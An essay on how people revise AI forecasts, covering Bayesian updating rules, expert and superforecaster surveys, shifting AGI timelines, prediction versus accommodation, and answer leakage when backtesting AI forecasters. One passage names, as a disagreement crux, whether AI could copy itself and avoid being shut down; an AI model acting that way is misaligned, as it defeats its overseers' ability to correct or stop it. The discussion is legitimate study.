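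A single record can reveal excessive swings. Suppose someone starts at 50% and then goes back and forth between 20% and 80% six times. A person who followed the rule would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of moving that much.

Suppose instead that the researcher climbs steadily from 30% to 100%, five points a month. Her movement totals only 0.035 while her uncertainty falls by 0.21, so she seems to have moved far too slowly. But perhaps in the first month she faced a 14% chance of news that would have ruled the event out, and a smaller chance each month after that. The news never came, so she was right to go up a little each time. Someone who starts at 30% and follows the rule has a 30% chance of ending at 100%, by this route or another. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record made up of very small moves can prove a mistake.

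Collecting many people's records helps only if they were reacting to different news. If a hundred forecasters all raise their forecasts after the same model is released, their revisions are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

AI timelines are even harder to judge, because people usually publish a year rather than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that nobody can rule out any sequence of average forecasts, however much it swings, without knowing how widely the possible outcomes are spread. A median date has a similar problem, and it can also move when the forecaster's opinion about AI hasn't changed. A forecaster who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about six and a half years away. Every year that AGI fails to arrive, his median moves a year later. He could have predicted each delay with 90% confidence, since he gave AGI only a 10% chance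 of arriving that year.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith wrote the essay partly because he had broken the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the kind of advanced AI he was worried about would exist by then at 65%. Together these numbers imply that he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8% once such AI existed. But when he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

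He thinks his feelings had not caught up with his beliefs. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. In the essay he imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of disaster at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate should already be 42%. But if they go by their feelings today, they may well say 10%, because GPT-6 doesn't seem real to them yet.

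The same reasoning applies to people waiting for a particular sign. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk below one in a thousand until a journal like *Nature* publishes the argument for it. If there is a 10% chance that *Nature* will, and the sceptic would then go above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of disaster should see less than a 1% chance of their estimate ever falling below 99%.

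Some people should expect to become more worried about AI as it advances. Carlsmith gives the example of a boatman who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill him. His risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely he will see no sign, and his risk will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely to come and likely to be safe is in a similar position. They can expect to worry a little more as AGI gets closer, but if their estimate of the risk jumps to 50%, something other than growing confidence that AGI is coming has changed their mind.

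This assumes that people's later judgments are better, which isn't always true. People who are afraid of flying know that a crash will seem more likely to them once they are on board, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He also warns against keeping a bad estimate for the sake of consistency. If last year's forecast was silly, it is better to say "oops" and change it at once than to revise it gradually.

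A reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* adds that repeated revisions in one direction can be rational when people are learning about something that changes slowly. Economists have discussed this in financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to shift in predictable directions. AI progress may be similar. Someone like Benjamin Todd, who had expected the 2024 speedup to partly fade, had reason to revise his views in the same direction with each further month of fast progress. Those revisions look predictable now, but in 2024 progress might still have slowed.

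### Nine months on the expert panel

Very few researchers have put the same question about AI to the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did so with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members had underestimated AI on most measures of its abilities. In the summer of 2025 it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, and in April and May 2026 it asked again. They answered on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level each group expected.

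| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A shift of only a fifth of a level can be reasonable, even though AI agents went from a disappointment to something programmers used every day in those nine months. The question was about society in 2040, and good coding agents in 2026 are only weak evidence about that. A panel member who had already put AI at the same level as electricity had little reason to move. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as the experts, as they should have if the news favoured the higher levels.

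The averages don't show how individual answers changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. It is odd that nearly as many fell that far as rose, since they had all lived through the same nine months. Some may have had good reasons. Others had probably forgotten how they interpreted the scale the first time, in which case part of the movement has nothing to do with AI.

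The panel's forecasts about the near future are easier to fault. On 20 April 2026, when the second survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already passed the public's forecast and was about 20 minutes short of the other two, with more than seven months of the year to go.

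The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. That was the pace before the middle of 2024. The horizon at 50% success had grown faster since then, and the experts had had almost two years to notice. Their median date for eight-hour tasks at 80% success was 2030. Even at the old pace, AI would go from 3.4 hours to eight in about nine months, or by the autumn of 2027. Either the typical expert expected progress to slow down sharply or many of them hadn't compared their two answers.

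### Thirteen years in one year

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. By 2022, that date had moved only one year, to 2060. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, a survey of 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for automating every occupation also moved from 2164 to 2116.

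The researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts in 2023. The 2022 survey had asked about dozens of specific tasks, including writing a secondary-school history essay and answering easily googled questions better than an expert. Respondents expected both to take years, but according to Planned Obsolescence, AI could do them within a few months. The 2016 forecasts were more accurate, though language and programming still advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

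It is unclear whether the researchers revised their forecasts by the right amount. Their date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, but their dates for the 32 individual tasks that appeared in both moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move than a date in the 2060s, but the size of the difference is still strange.

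The wording of the question changed the forecast date by more than the arrival of ChatGPT did. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance by certain fixed years. The first half's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second half's a wait of 34. The shift after ChatGPT was probably still real, because both waits were shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022.

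The surveys also reached different people each time, so they can't show whether any one researcher changed their mind. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) matched the answers of 49 people who replied in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

A larger group, surveyed for the first time in 2019, expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had said 2059. Three years of progress with language had brought the bestseller forecast forward by 25 years, but not the forecast for human-level AI, which was 2058 in 2016 and 2060 in 2019, averaged by the same method. Perhaps the 2019 group thought a machine could write a bestseller without being good at much else. Or they may have answered the question about human-level AI with a round number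 that felt far enough away.

Forecasts for mathematics also did not move earlier after 2023. Respondents that year expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054.

### Eighty hours of argument

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change people's views with arguments rather than events, offering bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert still gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

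Some participants later gave ordinary reasons for this. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast but had forgotten the details by the time anyone replied, often more than a week later. Most of the other team members were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant wondered whether putting people into teams had made them stubborn. The tournament may therefore have tested busy people's patience for written discussion as much as the strength of the arguments.

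When discussion did change forecasts, it didn't always improve them. On one question, about the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, the experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs a little, and both groups ended up between $100 million and $180 million. Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Wiblin estimates that the whole industry now spends perhaps $600 billion a year on AI equipment, so the experts would have done better to keep their original forecasts.

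In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

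Even that shift was partly due to events outside the project. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. The two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well.

The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They illustrate a fairly useful crux with a worried person whose forecast is 25% and who thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. She says in advance that she will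 drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 25%, as the rule requires.

The two groups agreed about much of what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in almost all economically important fields. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Most short-term progress in AI's abilities turned out to be a poor crux. Such a sceptic could be astonished by the Riemann proof and still, consistently with her own views, leave her estimate of catastrophe almost unchanged.

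Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers are well informed, but a group whose members mostly look to each other can stay wrong for a long time.

### The moving dates of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have one of the fullest public records of changing AI timelines. The AI Futures Project has collected their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 dates below are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues said only that the medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half since January.

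| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median forecast was close to 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027*. It had moved to 2028 by the time they published, and it moved later again that year. Lifland also pushed his own forecast back in the summer of 2025, partly because METR found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down and partly because the team had corrected errors in its model.

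Newspapers overstated this delay in January 2026 by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median of the end of 2030. This made a delay of about two and a half years look like about three and a half. The AI Futures Project names *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*, and adds that some papers also mistook the dates on its website for Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's more cautious settings. The project admits that it hadn't displayed the older medians prominently, and it has since changed the website.

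Within three months, both men had shifted their forecasts back towards earlier dates. They publish a separate date for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so both shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland.

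Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years at 80% success to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months. His judgement may be good, but it is much harder to check than a change in a measured trend.

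The table shows Kokotajlo moving his forecast later and then earlier again, as one would expect from somebody who reacts to news as it comes. Lifland's early record is more suspicious because he changed his median five times from 2021 to April 2025, each time to an earlier date. In 2021 he gave a little over a 10% chance that AI would transform the world by 2036. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies a slightly more than 50% chance by 2036. If the two milestones are roughly the same, he should have thought in 2021 that there was at most about a one-in-five chance of his estimate rising that high. Such a rise is unusual but hardly damning. Lifland says that he used to discount early dates because people who work on AI safety tend to favour them, and that one of his subsequent revisions came partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

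Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, talk every week, share a model and see the same evidence, but their forecasts are still about four years apart. A reader of the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update pointed out that they weren't getting any closer. In the published replies, one team member called this somewhat concerning and another admitted to increasing angst about it. Another reader preferred a forecasting group whose members felt no pressure to agree. The pair's continued disagreement makes it less surprising that strangers in a tournament couldn't settle a larger one.

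### Too little, too much or about right?

Studies of other subjects have found that people revise their views both too little and too much. Philip Tetlock found that experts on world politics revised their forecasts much less than Bayes' rule required. But Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the volunteers revised their forecasts about 20% too much. Prices on a sports-betting exchange moved only about 5% too much, and hardly too much at all once the economists removed the smallest bets.

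A later paper by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), may explain the difference. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, they found that people react too strongly to weak evidence and too weakly to strong evidence. The volunteers were revising their forecasts repeatedly as ordinary news came in, whereas many of Tetlock's experts had just seen a five-year forecast fail outright.

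Views about AI seem to follow this pattern, although nobody has tested this. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin points out that a combined index of 40 benchmarks had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024. GPT-5 was on trend when it came out in August 2025, but people treated it as a flop. Karpathy had a better model to try in December, so he was right to change his mind, but he and many others had probably been too pessimistic in October.

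People have been too slow to change their views in response to strong evidence. Jacob Steinhardt's contest forecasters greatly underestimated AI performance on the MMLU exam in both the first and second years. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey had just seen AI improve sharply on mathematics benchmarks, yet they still predicted that it was years away from writing a school essay. In 2026 the expert panel forecast time horizons as though the faster trend of the past two years were about to end. One run of errors in the same direction could be bad luck, and these three cases aren't independent evidence because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. But after two or three such misses, a forecaster can see which way the next one is likely to go and should already have allowed for it.

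Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a better example of revising a forecast after surprises. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering) explains why Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Two models at the end of 2025 had beaten Greenblatt's expectations. That was weak evidence by itself, since some models are bound to beat expectations, but the next model did so too.

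Greenblatt had also underestimated AI's time horizon on programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt had expected about four times. The post includes opposing evidence, such as AI's poor judgement, which was improving more slowly than its other abilities. Someone whose probability is 15% should give at most about a 50% chance that it will ever reach 30%, so an update of this size is not unusual. Greenblatt warns that the numbers are unstable and had shifted again, towards later dates, after another week's thought.

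When Wiblin brought his timeline forward by about a year in July 2026, he ignored the rapid growth in time horizons because he had expected it. He did count two surprises, that useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he would have guessed and that revenue had grown faster than almost anyone predicted. He weighed these against AI's continuing failures at messy work such as running a shop. Someone else could rightly move their timeline by three years on the same evidence, or not at all, depending on what they had expected in January.

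It is much harder to tell whether people have changed their views too little on the most distant questions. The panel's fifth of a level and the sceptics' 0.12% may reflect stubbornness or may be exactly right, and no one can check the first before 2040 or the second before 2100. The record is clearer for forecasts a year or two ahead. On the pace of AI progress, it mostly shows experts revising their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough.

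## Why does a prediction made in advance count for more?

To judge whether people changed their minds by the right amount, a reader has to know what they thought before, and a dated prediction is the best record of that. Many people also believe that a theory earns more support by predicting a result than by explaining it afterwards. Philosophers call fitting a theory to a known result "accommodation", and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it supports a theory less than prediction does.

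Suppose two analysts hold the same theory, that AI masters a kind of work soon after computers become able to check the answers. The early analyst published it in 2023 and predicted from it that AI would prove a famous theorem before it could run a shop. The late analyst thought of it last week, after reading about the Riemann proof and AI's troubles with shopkeeping. The theory and the facts are the same, so it isn't obvious why anyone should trust the early analyst more.

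### An argument about dates

The Victorian scholar William Whewell would have trusted the early analyst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he worried that anybody can adjust a hypothesis until it fits what observers have already seen, so a good fit with known facts shows little. But its author can't adjust it to fit a fact that nobody knows yet, so if it correctly predicts something surprising, either the author was lucky or there is some truth in it. Whewell thought luck so unlikely that the theory had to be true. That goes too far, because Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, also led to correct new predictions.

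Karl Popper wanted theories to rule something out, and he cared more about the risk that a prediction would fail than about its success. He contrasted the followers of Marx and Freud, who could explain anything that happened, with Einstein, whose theory gave a figure for how far the sun should bend starlight that astronomers could have found to be wrong. Popper thought that passing such a test allowed scientists to keep a theory for the time being, but didn't make it more probable. Imre Lakatos also preferred theories that lead to new predictions.

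John Stuart Mill, who argued with Whewell about this, wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientific thinkers. John Maynard Keynes argued more fully in 1921 that how well evidence supports a theory depends on the content of each, not on which came first. In his view, prediction only seems special because people who propose a theory before the evidence arrives usually have some other reason for it. If the prediction succeeds, the theory has both that reason and the new evidence behind it, while a theory made up to fit the evidence has only the evidence. If the prediction was a mere guess, Keynes wrote, the luck of its coming first "adds nothing whatever to its value".

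Keynes is plainly right about some cases. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of someone who calculates the average exam score of a class. The stated average fits the scores because the person derived it from them, and the scores could hardly support it better.

Other cases are harder for Keynes. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), Patrick Maher defended prediction with an imagined example. A man watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, which show no pattern, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. A woman writes down 100 results before anyone has tossed the coin, and her first 99 turn out to be right. She also predicted heads for the last toss. Nearly everyone would rather bet on her prediction than on his. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 600 billion billion billion attempts, so she almost certainly has some way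 of knowing the results in advance, even if nobody can see what it is. The man's 99 correct results are no evidence that he can do the same, because he had already seen those tosses.

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternated between tails and heads. It would then hardly matter whether someone had written the list beforehand, because anyone could see the pattern. In Maher's version, the date matters because it's the only clue to whether the list is based on some pattern or method.

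Keynes objected to the idea that the date of a prediction has value in itself, but he could accept that an advance prediction can be a sign of something else that matters. Most philosophers who still argue about prediction accept this, and one of them, Roger White, calls it uncontroversial. It also fits Stephen Brush's conclusion that physicists assessing Einstein's theory did not give the bending of starlight extra weight for having been predicted. They could examine the equations for themselves, but hardly anyone can examine a commentator's opinion about AI in the same way.

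### Following the accidents

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) argues that a successful prediction is evidence against overfitting, which is fitting a theory to the chance variation in data as well as to the trend. Any set of measurements contains some error or chance. Scores on an AI benchmark, for instance, rise partly because models improve and partly because one company happened to release its model in March instead of May. A straight line through 12 such scores will miss most of them by a little. A curve with enough bends can pass through all 12, but it will probably predict the thirteenth badly because it also follows the chance variation.

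One remedy, which comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, is to penalize a curve for each quantity that can be adjusted to fit the data. His method takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of a given type assigns to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable quantities. Suppose a straight line, which has two, gets −20 for its fit, and a curve with seven gets −17. After the subtraction, the line has −22 and the curve −24. The line's result is higher, so it should predict new scores better, even though the curve fits the old ones more closely.

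Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie, who end up with the same data. Penny bases her theory on the early part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie has all of it before she starts. If they propose the same theory, or if onlookers can work out Akaike's score for each, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if onlookers don't know the theories in detail, or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. They have no such evidence about Annie, though she may have been just as careful. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a bad method only when the person doing it takes no precautions against overfitting. Keynes's view that timing makes no logical difference is therefore compatible with Whewell's view that successful predictions are a reason for trust.

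Nobody can calculate Akaike's score for most theories about AI. The late analyst might say that AI masters any task whose results a computer can check, except in robotics, where data is scarce, and chip design, where the tests take too long. Each exception may be true, but it also adjusts the theory to fit known results, much as an extra parameter adjusts a curve, and nobody counts these adjustments. The early analyst had fewer results to fit the theory to. The late analyst can still gain the same advantage by writing down what the theory implies about next year.

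There is also an argument for fitting a theory to known results. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it, so somebody is less likely to have tampered with a result that came before the theory. This matters for AI forecasts because many forecasters grade their own. It's a good reason to have somebody else judge the forecasts, but not to stop making them.

### What "I would have said 50%" costs

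People regard it as close to faking data when a scientist pretends to have predicted a result she already knew. The pretence would be harmless if prediction were worth nothing. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field* (2013), take the reaction as a sign that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. Some arithmetic shows how much support a prediction can add, even when nobody is lying.

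Suppose view A gave some AI result a 60% chance beforehand, view B gave it 10%, and a listener finds the two views equally believable. If we imagine 100 cases where A is right and another 100 where B is right, the result should happen 60 times in the first group and 10 times in the second. A is right in 60 of those 70 cases, so when the result does happen, the listener's confidence in A should rise from 50% to 86%.

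Now suppose the person who holds view B never wrote down the 10%. After the result, she says B "would have" given that result 50%. The listener then counts 60 cases for A and 50 for B, and 60 out of 110 is only 55%.

| What B's holder says she gave the result | Listener's confidence in A afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10%, from a written record | 86% |
| 18%, from memory | 77% |
| 50%, from working out what B "would have" implied | 55% |

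She would remember 18% if knowing the outcome doubled the odds in her mind, as it did on average for Fischhoff's readers. So ordinary hindsight bias removes some of the listener's evidence, but a generous reconstruction removes nearly all of it. With the generous reconstruction, the result favours A by only 1.2 to one, instead of the original six to one. After three independent results like this, the written record would favour A by 216 to one, and the generous reconstructions by less than two to one.

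B's holder also reconstructs her prediction only when the result happens. If it hadn't happened, she would have kept her 10%, and the listener's confidence in A would have fallen to 31%. At the start, the listener should think the result has a 35% chance of happening. If he knows that B's holder will say 50% when it happens and 10% when it doesn't, he can expect his confidence in A to average 39% afterwards. He starts at 50%, so before he learns the result he can already expect to move towards B. That breaks the rule that a person's confidence today should equal the average of what he expects it to be later.

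Working out afterward what a view predicted can be fair if the view is specific enough. Anyone can calculate today what a seven-month doubling time implied for AI time horizons in 2026 and get the same answer they would have gotten in 2024. But "AI is overhyped" doesn't imply any particular number, so someone who held that view has to choose one already knowing what happened.

Before AI won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, Paul Christiano had published a probability of 8% that it would, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published one of at least 16%. Readers could therefore use the result to help judge which of them to trust. If Christiano had only remembered being doubtful, and had guessed afterwards that he would have said 15%, readers would have learned almost nothing from the result, because the two figures would have been so close.

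### When researchers had to name the outcome first

Scientists have a similar problem when one study measures many things. In the 1950s a statistician described a study that compared many aspects of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. If researchers make 20 unrelated comparisons, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

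Researchers can prevent this by naming the outcome that matters before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened when this practice became normal for large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
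|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Clear benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Clear harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose that measure as the main outcome, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, not far below the earlier 57%.

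Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They had only 55 trials, and a lot changed around 2000. They could rule out one explanation, that newer trials compared drugs with other drugs instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had taken a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Five of the earlier trials also found fewer deaths from any cause, compared with at most one of the later trials. That difference could be chance, but if it's real, registration probably doesn't explain it, since researchers have little room to redefine death. The best evidence that registration mattered is the 12 trials with a better-looking second measure. They show that researchers could have switched outcomes, but they don't show whether the earlier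 researchers did.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

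A true success rate of 96% is hard to believe, because psychologists would have to test almost nothing but true ideas, in studies that almost never missed an effect. But the gap between that rate and the one for registered reports doesn't measure the value of predicting in advance, because journals had also promised to publish the registered reports whatever they found. That put failures into print that would normally have gone unpublished. Psychologists may also choose the format for claims they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues say only that less selective publishing and fewer false alarms plausibly explain part of the gap.

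Registration commits the researchers, but their readers can still say that the result was obvious. Some economists therefore collect other people's forecasts before publishing their results. In 2019, Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed making this routine, and researchers can now do it through a website, the Social Science Prediction Platform. METR also collected forecasts for its trial of experienced programmers, so readers know that the slowdown surprised the economists who made them. Such forecasts show how surprising a result should be, but they aren't evidence that the research itself gets any better.

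### Asking AI to predict the past

The quickest way to test an AI forecasting system is to ask it about past events while trying to keep the outcomes from it. Developers call this backtesting. If the system has access to the outcomes, it is in the position of Maher's man who recites 99 tosses he has just watched.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a system is tested on past events, the answer can leak to it in several ways. The choice of questions can reveal it. A reasonable question in 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that gets this question in a 2025 test, and knows that the testers already have the answer, can deduce that she didn't. Search engines can also leak the answer, because they rank old pages using what people care about now. A search for "wuhan"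 limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff.

Testers usually rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later news. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 old forecasting questions. Google returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2017 database of missile launches that its owners had kept updating until 2023, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023.

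They then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked, and compared its Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with only clean pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

A leak can improve a model's score without revealing the whole answer. Suppose that, without a leak, a model would give a 20% chance to something that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.64. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which removes three-quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and point out that leaks help most with outcomes that surprised people. A backtest is therefore least reliable on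 the questions where a good forecaster would be most valuable.

It's also hard to tell from the scores whether a leak has happened. Testers often check whether a model does better on events from before its training ended. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only events from after their training, which the models couldn't have memorised. The check still wrongly suggested that four of the five had seen the answers, because they did better on the earlier events, where their general knowledge was fresher. With more careful methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in most of the models they tested, though their tests could have missed small leaks. They found signs of leakage in one model, GPT-5.5.

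Not every backtest is badly wrong. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models news summaries for 334 questions after the events had happened, and for another 130 questions on the day each one opened. The models did about equally well on both sets. Short summaries may leak less information about the outcome than whole web pages.

The clearest comparison comes from *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026). From 14 September 2026, the researchers followed 150 questions on which people were betting real money, and every two days they saved the results from several search services. After the bets had settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on. One service, Exa, returned results that all but stated the outcome for 92% of those questions. Some of these may be false alarms, since the same check flagged 10% of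 questions in pages saved before the outcome. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.08 using Exa's later results and 0.22 using pages that another service had returned while the questions were open.

On the full set of questions, using the saved pages, the model scored 0.218 just before the events, worse than the market prices' 0.176. The market also beat the four other models that Tao and colleagues tested. Anyone who saw only the 0.08 would have thought the model could beat the betting markets.

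Questions about future events are the stronger test because their answers don't exist yet and so can't leak, though they have other problems. In ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up.

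Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters last took part in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and Good Judgment argues that these estimates get less reliable every month. The company has an interest in the answer, but its objection is good, since nobody knows what those superforecasters would have said about questions they never saw. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

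ForecastBench also tells its entrants the current market price on some questions, so they can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given and none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came closest to beating it clearly. An AI system can therefore match the superforecasters on these questions without knowing anything that the market doesn't.

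## How do you write a prediction that can be checked?

Writing down a prediction helps only if people can later tell whether it came true. A usable record includes the event, the threshold for success, a date and the source for checking the result. It also includes a probability or a range, the reasons for it, and the news that would change the forecaster's mind.

### From a remark to a forecast

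Suppose the researcher from the bakery case predicts in December 2026 that AI will soon do real software work. No outcome could prove her wrong, because AI already writes a great deal of software and she can always define "real" work as whatever AI still gets wrong.

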